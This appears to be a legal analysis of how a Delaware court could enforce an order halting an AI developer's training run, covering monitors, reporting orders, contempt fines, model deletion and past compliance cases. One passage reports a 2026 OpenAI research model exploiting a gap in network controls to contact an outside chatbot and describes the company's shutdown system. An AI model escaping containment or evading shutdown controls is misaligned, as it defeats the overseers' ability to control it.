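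One solution is to divide the job, as Bromwich did. A retired judge or an experienced investigator could lead the team and deal with the court, while a few engineers did the technical work. Staff from government supercomputing centers know about schedulers and power use, though they may know less about the newest training methods. Everyone would disclose their investments and past employers, and agree not to work for the Developer or its rivals for a year or two. That last condition would put off some of the best candidates.

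The monitor would cost more than Bromwich did, but not much by the Developer's standards. Ten people working ten hours a day for 40 days, at $1,100 an hour each, would cost $4.4 million. The daily fine of $13.9 million calculated earlier would exceed that in under eight hours. A judge would presumably make the Developer pay for the monitor, at least once it had disobeyed. If the judge appointed the monitor before any violation, the judge might split the cost and reallocate it later.

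The Developer has a legitimate worry about trade secrets. Its training data, methods and model parameters could be worth billions to a rival, and the plaintiff might own shares in one. But the monitor can tell the plaintiff whether a forbidden job ran, when and for how long, without disclosing any of these secrets. The monitor's team would work on the Developer's premises and take away only the records it needs as evidence. Hashes help because they show whether a file has changed without revealing its contents. The court can keep technical details out of the public file, but if it has to rule on a disputed job, the judge, the plaintiff's lawyers and an outside expert bound to secrecy will need to see some of them.

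### A reporting order for the Developer

These paragraphs would follow the three already sketched:

> 4. Within 48 hours, and every Monday and Thursday after that, the Developer shall file a statement sworn by a person with direct knowledge of its computing systems. The statement shall list (a) every site where the Developer or an affiliate owns, rents or uses more than 500 AI chips; (b) every job since the date of this order that used more than 500 chips at once, with its job number, start and end times, and any model whose parameters it changed; and (c) every copy of the model in Schedule A and where it is stored. The chief executive shall certify whom they asked in order to confirm that the statement is complete.
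>
> 5. The Developer shall preserve all scheduler logs, checkpoints, power readings and cloud bills from the date of this order, and suspend any automatic deletion of them.
>
> 6. The Monitor named in Schedule C may inspect these records and sites at any hour without notice, and may interview anyone who works on training, without a manager present. The Monitor shall report a suspected violation to the Court and the parties within 24 hours, and shall not otherwise disclose the Developer's technical information.
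>
> 7. The Developer shall pay the Monitor at the rates in Schedule C. It may ask the Court to review a bill or a request for access, but shall provide access while the Court decides.

The 500-chip threshold keeps the reports short. A single job just under the threshold would need more than four years to finish the remaining work. But the Developer could link forty such jobs together, so the monitor should look for groups of similar jobs. Paragraph 7 is there because of Apple, but the Developer could still ask an appeals court to suspend the monitor's access, as Apple did. Even a short suspension would benefit the Developer.

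A missed report would itself be a violation. The plaintiff could prove it from the court's own file, without experts, and a daily fine for a missing document is the kind of civil sanction courts have long accepted.

### Sending someone to stop the run

If the monitor finds the run still going after the deadline in the stop order, the judge can use Rule 70(a) to appoint someone else to stop it at the Developer's expense. The rule covers temporary orders as well as final judgments, so the judge wouldn't have to wait for a trial. Judges have traditionally used this power for acts like signing a deed, but the text also covers "any other specific act", which should include shutting down the jobs listed in paragraph 2 of the stop order.

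The appointed person could be an engineer from the monitor's team. This would cost perhaps a few days' pay, but the engineer would need the Developer's passwords and someone to let them in. If the Developer refused to provide these, a cloud provider might be more helpful. Under Rule 70(a), the engineer's act has the same effect as if the Developer had done it, so the engineer could tell the provider to cancel the training job, and the provider could treat this as the Developer's own instruction. A provider that knew about the order would also risk contempt if it kept the job running.

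OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that the technical part can be quick, although its first attempt went badly. On September 20, a research model that was supposed to stay offline found a gap in the network controls and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

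OpenAI linked this incident to the pause described earlier, which also covered evaluating its most capable models and running them with tools. The company said it expected to pause again, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (Condon, 2026).

By November, OpenAI had a faster way to stop a job. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs in which a model produces output, and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Each job must repeatedly request permission to use the model, and the system denies these requests once someone has marked the job for termination, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from permissions that the system has temporarily stored. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the system denies all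 requests by default.

The 35 seconds apply to model output, not training. Reinforcement learning needs the model to keep attempting tasks, so cutting off its output soon leaves the training without new material. A run that learns only from existing text doesn't need any output, and OpenAI doesn't say in its description that Control Room can stop one. Engineers would have to cancel it through the scheduler. Even so, the stop took two and a half hours after the automatic system failed, so the 24 hours in the sketched order look generous. If the Developer had a system like OpenAI's and a listed job was still running the next day, it could hardly blame the delay on technical limits.

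Rule 70(a) works only for jobs the court knows about. It also doesn't prevent a restart, since the Developer could load another copy of the checkpoint as soon as the engineer left. The monitor would have to keep checking the scheduler while the stop order lasted.

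## What can the court do if the training has already finished?

A daily fine puts pressure on the Developer only while there is training left to stop. When the run ends, the Developer still owes the daily fines that have built up, but any further fine for the same 40 days would be punishment, which requires a criminal proceeding. If the court first imposes a fine after the run has ended, the Developer owes no coercive fine for that run.

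### How long sanctions take

Three Delaware cases give an idea of the odds. The last column assumes that the Developer keeps training from the moment the stop order takes effect and that its case moves at the same speed.

| Case | Measured from | Measured to | Days | The Developer's run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream TV, 2022 | Sham transfer of shares | Contempt ruling | 3 | 37 days left |
| The $10 million loan, 2026 | Order to show cause | Contempt ruling | 54 | Finished 14 days earlier |
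| Wilmington dockworkers, 1973–74 | First work stoppage | Appeal ruling, still no sanction | 434 | Finished over a year earlier |

The dockworkers had stopped work for about an hour, despite an injunction against striking at the city's port. The Court of Chancery refused to find contempt. In May 1974 the Delaware Supreme Court decided that their union could be in civil contempt, and sent the case back for the trial judge to consider what remedy, if any, the city should get.

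The Stream TV ruling took a weekend, but the offenders had reported their own conduct to the court by letter within hours, which the Developer wouldn't do. If a monitor needed two weeks to find the run and the judge ruled three days later, 23 days would remain, and a fine of $13.9 million a day would reach about $320 million by the end. In the loan case, Laster decided eight days after the last submission, so most of the 54 days went on responses and the hearing. A judge can shorten those steps but not eliminate them.

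### Prosecuting the Developer

Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience, so the court can impose it even after the training run is over. The leading Delaware case arose from a divorce. A court order required Michael DiSabatino to leave Mary Anne Salicete alone. He poured wine over her head in a tavern, then drove to her house at 3:30 a.m. and insulted her from his car. The Family Court ordered him to pay her $1,500 and warned that the amount would double with each new violation. By November 1994 it had reached $6,000 for a visit to her home during which he threatened to kill her, and $12,000 for another visit the next day. He didn't pay, and the judge jailed him until he did.

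In *DiSabatino v. Salicete* (1996), the Delaware Supreme Court reversed all of this in an opinion by Justice Holland, although it agreed that the Family Court had to do something. The payments didn't match any loss Salicete had suffered, and DiSabatino couldn't reduce them by behaving better afterwards. That made them criminal fines, and $18,000 was serious enough to entitle him to a jury. DiSabatino was an individual in a divorce case, but a fine large enough to affect the Developer would presumably also be serious enough to entitle it to a jury.

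The exact threshold for requiring a jury is less clear. In *State Ex Rel. Buckson v. Mancari*, Carey (1966) noted that Delaware's constitution generally preserves the right to a jury when the punishment exceeds a $100 fine or 30 days in jail, but he didn't decide whether that applied to contempt. Federal judges can impose up to six months in jail for contempt without a jury, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury Trial*, an archived page from its manual for prosecutors.

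Neither the Court of Chancery nor the Family Court has juries. Holland's solution for the Family Court was a trial before a judge, after which a convicted defendant can have a completely new trial before a jury in the Superior Court. He also wrote that a court without criminal jurisdiction, such as the Court of Chancery, can still punish contempt of its own orders. A contempt case against the Developer might therefore follow the same two-trial procedure.

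The plaintiff can't prosecute the Developer for criminal contempt. Criminal contempt in the Court of Chancery has historically been prosecuted in the name of the State, as Duffy (1974) pointed out in the dockworkers' case, *City of Wilmington v. General Teamsters Local Union 326*. Holland said a judge should ordinarily ask the public prosecutor first, and appoint a private lawyer only if the prosecutor refuses. That lawyer must be disinterested, which rules out the lawyers who won the stop order. If Delaware's attorney general had won the order, the Developer would probably object to the same office prosecuting, and it isn't clear whether the objection would succeed.

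The prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt and can't try the defendant again after an acquittal. In the 1966 case, the State accused Vincent Mancari of violating an injunction against gambling at a house in Wilmington. The trial judge excluded some of the State's evidence and found Mancari not guilty. The State appealed the evidence ruling, but Carey dismissed the appeal because the State couldn't try Mancari again even if the judge had been wrong.

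A plaintiff therefore has a reason to keep civil and criminal contempt separate. The judge in the dockworkers' case had called the proceeding "quasi-criminal". Duffy treated the criminal part as over, because an acquittal is final, and reviewed only the civil part. He upheld the decision to clear the union's officers, but not the decision to clear the union, because the union was responsible for its members' mass action. The Developer could likewise be in contempt even if nobody could prove which executive ordered the violation.

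### A $100,000 fine or a $60 billion one

The attorney general can also act more directly by bringing charges in an ordinary criminal court. The Delaware Code's *Criminal contempt* makes intentionally disobeying an injunction a class A misdemeanor. Under the Code's *Criminal liability of organizations*, a company is guilty of a misdemeanor if an employee commits it on the company's behalf while doing their job, so the company would be guilty if an engineer knowingly restarted the run for it.

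A person faces at most a year in jail and a $2,300 fine, according to the statute quoted in WomensLaw's *Sentence for misdemeanors*. A company whose crime injures nobody normally faces a fine of at most $100,000, which the Developer would earn back in about 17 seconds if its $20 billion arrived evenly over the 40 days. But if the company made money from the offense, the Delaware Code's *Fines for organizations* lets a judge instead fine it three times its gain, which would be $60 billion on a gain of $20 billion.

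I'd be surprised if a judge ever imposed it.

The statute counts only gains the company has actually made, not forecasts. Since 2012, a jury has had to find any fact that raises a criminal fine above its normal maximum, so the prosecutor would have to prove the size of the gain beyond a reasonable doubt. Part of the model's value also comes from the first 60 days of training, which were legal. Still, even a proven gain of $1 billion would allow a $3 billion fine, which the Developer's lawyers would argue is excessive under the US Constitution.

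Criminal contempt has also been rare in the Court of Chancery. Duffy knew of no such proceeding there between 1966 and 1974. In an older case, *State v. Nouris*, the penalty was $25 plus costs, or 30 days in the workhouse if the man didn't pay. Judges still threaten it, though. During a strike by 40,000 Verizon workers, Laster warned two union locals that he might hold them in criminal contempt if the violence continued, according to WHYY's *Delaware judge tells Verizon unions strike violence is unacceptable*.

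### Can a pardon erase it?

The governor might be able to pardon an offense against Delaware, though the president can't. Under the Delaware Constitution, the governor can cancel fines without anyone else's approval, but must explain the reasons in writing to the legislature. A pardon also needs a written recommendation from a majority of the five-member Board of Pardons. One member is the chancellor, who heads the court the Developer would have defied.

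The text of the pardon power excludes only impeachment, so read literally it covers criminal contempt. The US Supreme Court read the president's similar power that way in 1925, when it upheld clemency for a Chicago man who had violated a Prohibition injunction. A Delaware judge resisting a pardon could cite Holland, who wrote that a court punishing contempt under its inherent power isn't conducting a criminal prosecution. The 1925 decision also distinguished civil contempt, where the remedy belongs to the other party. On that view, a pardon wouldn't cancel compensation or lift an order against using the model.

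### Compensation

A civil court can still make the Developer pay for the harm it caused. Duffy described the general rule that a disobedient party can owe the injured party compensation even after the disobedience has ended. This works well when the loss has a clear dollar amount. Although Laster declined to hold the Verizon locals in contempt, he told them to pay for repairs to the cars that strikers had damaged.

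Compensation works badly when the harm is a risk to the public. Suppose the judge issued the stop order because the model might help someone cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $1 million if the finished model adds a one in a million chance of that disaster, $100 million if it adds a 1 in 10,000 chance, and $10 billion if it adds a 1 in 100 chance. Respectable experts could easily disagree by that much, and the disaster might never happen. There is also nobody in particular to compensate, because the risk falls on everyone.

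A shareholder might have even less to claim, since finishing the model could raise the share price. The remaining claims are mostly for legal fees, the monitor's bills and perhaps a state's spending on extra precautions. If the model later caused a disaster, the victims could sue for their actual losses, but the Developer might not have enough money to pay them.

### Taking the profits

A judge can measure what the company gained instead of what the plaintiff lost. The best authority is a 1932 US Supreme Court case about shoe lasts, the foot-shaped blocks used to make shoes. Krentler-Arnold, a Michigan company, sued in Massachusetts over its patents for hinged lasts. It lost, and the court permanently barred it from making or selling lasts that used its opponents' patented hinge. The company then brought out a "sliding link" hinge, which it called a new invention.

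The trial judge found that this was deliberate contempt and awarded the patent owners $39,576.26, the company's profits from the forbidden sales, plus expenses. The appeals court struck the profits from the award because nobody had shown that the patent owners had lost anything. In *Leman v. Krentler-Arnold Hinge Last Co.* (1932), Chief Justice Hughes restored the profits. He wrote that civil contempt is meant to compensate, but that compensation can include the wrongdoer's profits as well as the victim's losses. He also rejected the company's argument that it no longer had any presence in Massachusetts. The permanent injunction kept the company answerable to the court that issued it, so notice was enough.

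The Developer can argue, with good reason, that patent cases are different. A patent owner has a right to the invention, so a court can treat the infringer as having earned the money on the owner's behalf. A plaintiff who sued for a stop order doesn't own the Developer's model and may not have lost any sales to it. Calling $20 billion "compensation" for that plaintiff would be hard to justify, and if the payment isn't compensation, it starts to look like a criminal fine.

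Hughes's decision is about federal courts, so a Delaware judge could follow it but wouldn't have to. Under Delaware equity law, courts can make disloyal executives give up their profits. In 1939 the Delaware Supreme Court made Charles Guth, the president of a candy company, hand over the Pepsi-Cola shares he had acquired using the company's money and staff. That case wasn't about contempt, but a shareholder suing on the Developer's behalf could use it against an executive whose stock had risen sharply because of the forbidden run. Any money recovered would go to the Developer.

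An accounting of profits would be hard to apply to the Developer itself, because the $20 billion is an increase in the company's value rather than profit. AI developers can be worth hundreds of billions of dollars while losing money. The Developer would deduct chips, electricity and salaries from its sales, and might report no profit at all in the model's first year. If any profit remained, the Developer would argue that most of it came from the legal part of the training.

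### Taking the model out of use

Instead of chasing the money, the judge could go after the model. Laster (2022), in *In re Stream TV Networks, Inc. Omnibus Agreement Litigation*, confirmed that a court can issue a new injunction to enforce an old one. After the run, these paragraphs could follow the seven already sketched:

> 8. The Developer shall not use, sell, copy or give anyone access to any version of the model in Schedule A saved after the stop order took effect, or any model trained from its parameters or on its outputs.
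>
> 9. Within 48 hours, the Developer shall deliver one copy of each such version to the Custodian named in Schedule D, delete all other copies, and file a sworn list of where they were stored and who had access to them.
>
> 10. Paragraph 8 ends 40 days after the Court lifts the stop order.

This makes the daily fine available again. The Developer can't undo the training, but it can deliver a drive and switch off a product, so a fine for each day it refuses is civil. The Developer also has no endpoint it can rush to reach, because the fine can keep growing for as long as the model stays in use.

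There is some precedent for making companies delete models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer-protection law, settled with Everalbum, which made a photo-storage app. The agency had accused Everalbum of misleading users about facial recognition and of keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum agreed to delete the photos and the models it had developed with them. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted a similar term in 2022 over data from children who used its weight-loss app.

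Both companies agreed to the terms of these settlements, so the settlements don't show that a court would order deletion over a company's objection, even if they make it look like a normal remedy. Both companies had built their models from data they allegedly shouldn't have used, whereas the Developer's data may be legal. Neither company gave up a model worth anywhere near $20 billion.

Paragraph 9 keeps one copy because deletion is irreversible. If an appeals court later decided that the judge should never have issued the stop order, the Developer could get its model back. A prosecutor may also need the checkpoints as evidence. Paragraph 10 is based on the Apple case, where a permanent ban on Apple's commissions failed on appeal partly because Apple had no way to get it lifted. The 40 days are the time an obedient Developer would have needed to finish the model once the judge let it resume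 training.

Hidden copies are the main difficulty. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, so the court could never be certain that the Developer had deleted every copy. Sales of the model would be much easier to detect, since a product needs customers. Private use would be harder to detect than sales but easier than a hidden copy. The Developer could have the model write code or design experiments for its own researchers, and outsiders would see only that the company was doing well. To detect this, the monitor would have to check which models the company's chips were running.

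### Twenty-six minutes of ownership

The court can also take away the company's title to property. Laster did this in Stream TV, and he saw it only as restoring the position his order was meant to secure, not as punishment.

Stream TV Networks, which developed glasses-free 3D screens, had defaulted on its debts. In 2020 a committee of its board agreed to give all its assets to SeeCubic, a new company controlled by Stream's two main lenders, in return for the lenders cancelling what Stream owed them. Stream's controlling shareholders, the Rajan brothers, fought the deal. Laster thought the deal was probably valid and enforced it, and SeeCubic took the assets. In June 2022 the Delaware Supreme Court held that the deal had needed the approval of a class of shareholders who never gave it.

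Laster then ordered SeeCubic to return everything as quickly as possible. The main asset was 1,000 shares in Technovative, a Delaware subsidiary. SeeCubic stalled, arguing that Hawk, one of the lenders, would only seize the shares again because Hawk claimed that Stream owed it more than £350 million. Hawk asked for permission to seize them, but Laster refused on September 28 because Stream was supposed to have a chance to run its business and deal with its creditors first.

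Two days later, at 11:45 a.m., SeeCubic told the court that it had transferred the shares to Stream. At 12:08 p.m., Hawk's lawyer sent Technovative a dense two-page demand for the shares. At 12:11, 26 minutes after the letter to the court, Shad Stastney, who controlled Technovative, SeeCubic and the other lender, replied that he had put the shares in Hawk's name. By 1:18, Hawk had replaced Technovative's directors with Stastney alone and adopted fourteen pages of new bylaws.

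Stream filed an emergency motion that afternoon. The other side answered on Saturday, Stream replied on Sunday, and Laster ruled on Monday. He reasoned that nobody could have written those documents in the time available, so the parties had planned it all in advance. SeeCubic had sent Hawk its instructions the day before. Laster held SeeCubic, Hawk and Stastney in contempt, cancelled Hawk's ownership and gave the shares to Stream.

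Laster also barred all three from interfering for ten days. Stream wanted a much longer ban, but it was already failing in 2020, and he didn't want to leave it much better off than it was then. He knew of no earlier ruling that had used the rule to transfer shares. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Orders Extraordinary Remedy, Unwinding a Transaction* (2022), a law firm's note to clients, called the decision a warning to parties who follow the letter of an order and ignore its purpose.

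### Could a judge transfer the model?

The power Laster used is now in Rule 70(b). If the Delaware Court of Chancery has jurisdiction over property, it can take title from any party and give it to someone else, with the same effect as a signed transfer. Applying this rule to the Developer's model raises two problems.

Stream was getting back something it already owned, but the plaintiff suing the Developer never owned the model. A judge who gave the plaintiff a $20 billion asset would be rewarding it and punishing the Developer. The judge would more plausibly transfer title to a custodian, who would hold the model until the stop order ended and then return it.

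It's also unclear whether the court has jurisdiction over the model. The statute that gives it jurisdiction over a Delaware company's shares doesn't cover a file of parameters stored on drives that may be in Texas. The Developer's rights in the file are probably trade secret rights, which US law treats as property for at least some purposes. A plaintiff could argue that a Delaware company's trade secret is located where the company is chartered. A judge might accept that, but the Developer would certainly appeal.

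The judge can avoid the argument in two ways. If the Developer keeps the model in a Delaware subsidiary, the judge can transfer the subsidiary's shares, as in Stream TV. Otherwise, the judge can order the Developer itself to hand over the model. Courts of equity have long ordered people within their jurisdiction to act on property outside it. In 1750 England's Lord Chancellor enforced an agreement about the borders of Maryland, Pennsylvania and what is now Delaware, although the land was across the Atlantic.

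Title to the model would still be worth having. A cloud provider that kept serving the model, or a customer that bought access to it, would be dealing in property that the Developer no longer had the right to sell, and large companies would probably avoid that. Title would do little about a copy that someone kept privately.

### What the engineers know

The Developer learns things from a training run that aren't in the model file. After 100 days its engineers know which data helped, which settings made the run crash and how well a model of that size performs. They could use this knowledge to train the next model faster. A judge can seize their notes and forbid the Developer to use the logs from the last 40 days, but the engineers will still remember which methods worked.

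Trade secret law deals with a similar problem. When a company has used a stolen secret, a Delaware judge can keep an injunction in force after the secret becomes public, for long enough to cancel the company's head start. The same reasoning could justify extending the ban in paragraph 10 beyond 40 days. If experts thought that the Developer's new knowledge would save it three months on its next model, the judge could add three months. The estimate would be rough, and a longer ban would look more like punishment.

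A delay protects the Developer's rivals better than it protects the public. If the judge stopped the training because the finished model could be dangerous, the danger starts when the model exists, and an employee or a foreign government could steal a copy before the custodian arrives. If the Developer had already posted the parameters for public download, the order would cover its own copies and those of anyone working with it, but other people who had downloaded the parameters could keep them.

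## What has made defiant parties comply in the past?

A stop order is most useful if the Developer complies while the run is still going. Past cases offer some evidence about what makes defiant parties comply, but in two of the best-documented Delaware cases the party apparently never did.

### Keynetics: from legal fees to dissolution

Keynetics, an Idaho technology company with a Delaware charter, is an S corporation, so its shareholders pay the income tax on its profits and the company pays none. It could lose that status if another corporation owned any of its shares, so its charter lets it block transfers that put the status at risk. In 2017 three shareholders put their shares into a trust. Gary Lutin controlled the trust through a company he ran, which was the trustee.

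In 2023 the trust agreed to a court judgment that made interests in the trust subject to the same restriction. That October the trustee announced that an investor, John Tully, would transfer his interest to a corporation whose president was Lutin. If Keynetics objected, it could buy the shares instead. Keynetics refused and went back to the Delaware Court of Chancery, and the trust ignored the order to show cause.

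The sanctions then increased in steps, as Seitz recounted when the case reached the Delaware Supreme Court. In January 2024 the trial court made the ban more explicit and ordered the trust to pay Keynetics' legal costs of $117,450. The trust did not appeal or pay. It tried two more transfers, supposedly to raise the money.

After a hearing in June 2024, the court held the trust in contempt, declared both transfers void and fined the trust $3,000 a day. It made Lutin jointly liable for the new legal costs and fined him another $3,000 a day for as long as the trust left those costs unpaid. It also warned that it would dissolve the trust if the trust didn't pay within 30 days of a further judgment. In July the trustee announced another transfer from Tully to Lutin's corporation. This time it described the deal as a transfer of interests in the shares rather than in the trust, and said the ban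 didn't cover it.

When the trust finally argued its case, it said it couldn't pay because it had no assets. The court pointed out that the trust had hired several law firms. On January 27, 2025, the court ordered the trust dissolved (Montgomery 2025, *Chancery Orders Tech Co. Trust Dissolved, Sanctions Trustee*). It also made Lutin and the trustee liable for the unpaid sums, including $109,793 for the second round of legal costs, and barred both from any entity that held Keynetics shares.

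The $3,000 daily fines had no visible effect. If the trust's own fine ran from the June hearing until the dissolution, it came to about $645,000, but a fine puts little pressure on someone who doesn't intend to pay it. The threat of dissolution was also weaker than it looked, because the court forgot to approve the amount of the second award. As a result, the order containing the threat became final only in March 2025, two months after the dissolution.

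Seitz upheld everything in October 2025. He compared dissolving the trust to dissolving a solvent corporation, which requires something like gross mismanagement or an imminent danger of great loss, and thought Lutin's persistence after a specific warning was extreme enough. Lutin also relied on a statute that limits trustees' personal liability, but Seitz answered that it covers damages owed to other people, not sanctions for contempt.

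The Delaware Court of Chancery has dissolved a business that disobeyed its orders. *Kaufman v. DNARx LLC* (2023) was a loan dispute involving a medical research start-up. According to Mondaq's *Chancery Orders LLC's Dissolution as Sanction*, the company had lied, destroyed evidence and ignored numerous orders, and the court had a receiver liquidate it.

Dissolution works without the offender's cooperation, but I doubt any judge would dissolve the Developer to stop one training run. It would end a business with thousands of employees and many paying customers when a narrower order would do. Dissolution was also slow in Keynetics, where 388 days passed between the first award of legal costs and the dissolution.

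### A receiver who couldn't reach China

ZST Digital Networks, whose executives eventually faced arrest warrants, supplied equipment to cable television operators in Henan province through a chain of companies in the British Virgin Islands and Hong Kong. In late 2011 it reported over $100 million in assets and about $11 million in debts. Its auditors resigned in March 2012, saying it had obstructed their checks on its cash. When Peter Deutsch, a large shareholder, asked for its records, ZST told him to come to China. It then ignored his lawsuit, and he won by default.

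In March 2013 Laster held ZST in contempt. He gave Deutsch the right to sell his shares back to the company at $8.21 each, or about $32.3 million in all, and appointed Robert Seiden as receiver. The law firm Dorsey (2013) thought the court was losing patience with Chinese companies that ignored Delaware law.

Section 322 of Delaware's corporation statute makes a corporation's failure to obey a Delaware court's order on time "sufficient ground" for appointing a receiver. Laster let Seiden, ZST's receiver, seize and sell the company's property anywhere in the world, take over its bank accounts and sign documents in its name.

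Laster later described how Seiden used these powers. Within three weeks, a federal court in New York had let him seize records from ZST's accountants, its investor relations firm and a former chief financial officer. He replaced the directors of the companies in the British Virgin Islands. By late July 2013, a court there had dismissed a challenge from Bo Zhong, ZST's chief executive. Seiden also replaced the only director in Hong Kong.

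But the business was in China, where Bo was still in charge. Seiden tried to sell the Hong Kong company that owned it, and one bidder offered $15 million, subject to conditions. The bidder withdrew because Bo and his son Lin wouldn't let it into the facility. A second attempt to sell the company met the same obstruction.

In 2015 Seiden had the Hong Kong company remove Bo from the Chinese business and demand its official seals, which carry legal authority in China. Bo responded by moving about $3 million of real estate and other assets to a company that Lin controlled. A Chinese court dismissed Seiden's lawsuit over this on technical grounds. In 2016 Bo agreed to the outline of a settlement after a full day of talks in China, then backed out once Seiden had gone home. Seiden spent another year trying diplomatic channels. (The first seven months of his work alone had cost about $2 million.)

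The Zhongs sent a lawyer to the Delaware court only in March 2018, after Seiden had asked for their arrest. They argued that they couldn't be in contempt of orders against ZST because a receiver now ran the company and they no longer acted for it. Laster called this "sophistry" because the Zhongs still controlled the property in practice. There are no reports that the arrest warrants of January 2019 led to an arrest, or that Deutsch ever saw the records he had asked for in 2012.

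The Developer would be much easier to compel, because its offices, managers and most of its bank accounts are in the United States, where Seiden got results in weeks. A receiver with his powers could instruct the cloud provider in the Developer's name, and a head of training who ignored the receiver couldn't use the Zhongs' argument to avoid contempt. A judge who thought a full receivership too drastic could limit the receiver's control to the computing clusters.

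### Yonkers and the $100 fine

The most effective fine among these cases, against the city of Yonkers, started at $100. In 1985 a federal judge, Leonard Sand, found that Yonkers, just north of New York City, had concentrated its subsidized housing in one area to preserve racial segregation. In January 1988 the city agreed to pass a law encouraging developers to build such housing elsewhere, but it then backed out. According to the U.S. government's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, Yonkers promised to return nearly $30 million in federal funds if it didn't have to allow public housing in white neighborhoods.

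On July 26 Sand gave the city until August 1 to pass the law. After that, the city would owe $100 for the first day, and the fine would double each day. Council members who voted against the law would owe $500 a day each and face jail from August 10. The council voted no, four to three, and on August 2 Sand held the city and the four members in contempt.

According to *Spallone v. U.S.*, the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling that September on whether to suspend the sanctions, the city would have owed over $1 million after two weeks and over $26 billion after four under Sand's original schedule. The appeals court's cap of $1 million a day, which applied from day 15, was still slightly more than the city's entire budget of about $923,000 a day, or $337 million a year.

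The appeals court paused the fines on August 9 while it considered the case. On September 1 the Supreme Court refused to suspend the city's fines any longer but suspended the sanctions against the four council members. The city's emergency plan called for closing all the libraries and parks, cutting garbage collection and laying off about 447 people, then another 1,100 within four weeks. On September 9 the council passed the law, five to two.

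This was 38 days after the contempt finding, although the fines had been on hold for more than three weeks of that time. Two of the four holdouts, Nicholas Longo and Peter Chema, had changed their votes. Neither was paying a personal fine at that point, so the fine on the city was probably the main reason they switched. They might still have worried that the Supreme Court would reinstate the personal sanctions.

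Sand had got a faster result in January, when the city was stalling over a different housing plan. He gave the city two days and threatened it with the same schedule of fines, but no sanctions against individuals. The council agreed later that day.

The council members took their own case to the U.S. Supreme Court and won. In *Spallone v. United States* (1990), five justices held that Sand should have fined the city alone first, and considered personal sanctions only if that failed within a reasonable time. Chief Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that weighing the city's finances is a normal part of a council member's job, but that a personal fine makes members vote to protect their own money instead of the interests of the people who elected them. Justice William Brennan, writing for the four dissenters, called the council members "the true source of the impasse" and thought that Sand,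 who had dealt with them for years, knew better than the Supreme Court what would move them.

The Developer's directors would quote Rehnquist to argue that the judge should sanction the company first. Their case is weaker than the council members' was, because they are not elected legislators and Delaware law already forbids them to break the law for profit. A judge could also reasonably decide not to wait to see whether a fine works when only 40 days remain.

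### Twitter gives in quickly, then X doesn't

The 2023 fine against Twitter is weaker evidence, though it seems to have worked even faster. As Pan (2023) recounted in *In re Sealed Case*, the search warrant for Donald Trump's account data required Twitter to hand everything over by January 27. Twitter didn't dispute the warrant, but it refused to produce anything until the court ruled on its objection to a separate order that barred it from telling Trump.

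At a hearing on February 7, the judge refused to wait and threatened Twitter with the doubling fine if it missed the 5 p.m. deadline. Twitter delivered part of the data on time. It delivered the rest 51 hours late, at 8:06 p.m. on February 9, and the judge counted the delay as three days.

The $350,000 total was less than a thousandth of a percent of the $40 billion the company had sold for, but it would have passed $40 billion on day 20 if Twitter had held out. Still, Twitter had already preserved the data and gained little by withholding it once the judge refused to wait, so it would probably have complied within days under a much smaller fine.

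Eighteen months later the same company, now called X and still under Elon Musk's control, held out much longer in Brazil. Alexandre de Moraes, a justice of Brazil's Supreme Court, had ordered it to block accounts that he accused of spreading disinformation and attacking democracy. X refused, and the fines accumulated. According to X, Moraes threatened to arrest its legal representative. X closed its Brazilian office on August 17, 2024, so it no longer had a representative in the country who could be arrested.

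Brazilian law requires a company like X to have a local representative, and Moraes gave it 24 hours to name one. He also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's company SpaceX, reasoning that the two businesses belonged to one group. When the deadline passed, he ordered internet providers to block X throughout Brazil and threatened anyone who got around the block with a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day.

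X had roughly 20 million users in Brazil, and its rival Bluesky gained more than two million users within days of the block. In mid-September Moraes had 18.35 million reais, about $3.3 million, transferred from X's and Starlink's bank accounts to the government. X briefly became available again through a technical change. It called this inadvertent, but Moraes fined it again. X then named a representative, blocked the user accounts at issue and paid the remaining fines. Moraes lifted the block on October 8, after 39 days.

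The fines totaled 28.6 million reais, a little over $5 million. X could have paid that at any time, and its position didn't change when the court took most of the money directly from the bank. Losing the Brazilian market seems the most likely reason X complied, though Moraes applied so many kinds of pressure at once that nobody can really separate their effects.

### Orders to stop AI training

No court or regulator appears to have stopped a company from training an AI model altogether. The nearest precedents are orders from privacy regulators, which covered only some people's data.

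Italy's data protection authority issued one of the earliest stop orders against a frontier developer. On March 30, 2023, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, partly because it saw no legal basis for collecting so much data to train models. OpenAI could have faced a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was higher. The company made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy almost immediately, and restored it on April 28 after adding privacy notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training.

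In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises X in the European Union, took X to the Irish High Court for using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot that Musk's xAI was developing. Within days, and before the judge had to rule, X agreed to suspend its use of the posts it had collected between May 7 and August 1. It called the regulator's request unwarranted, but in September it made the commitment permanent. xAI had released its next model, Grok-2, less than a week after X's first promise, so the agreement took away some training data but apparently caused no delay.

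In July 2024, Brazil's data protection agency ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' posts to train AI, with a fine of 50,000 reais for each day of noncompliance. Meta took in about that much revenue every two seconds in 2023. The company complained that the order was a step backwards for innovation, but it complied, and also switched off its generative AI features in Brazil. The agency lifted the ban at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify users and make it easier for them to opt out.

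Clearview AI, by contrast, appears not to have paid its penalties in France. The American company built a facial recognition system from billions of photos it had copied from the internet. In October 2022 the French privacy regulator fined it €20 million and gave it two months to stop collecting photos of people in France and delete those it had. After that it would owe €100,000 for each day it was late. Clearview sent no proof of compliance, so in 2023 the regulator added €5.2 million. The company says it has no business in France.

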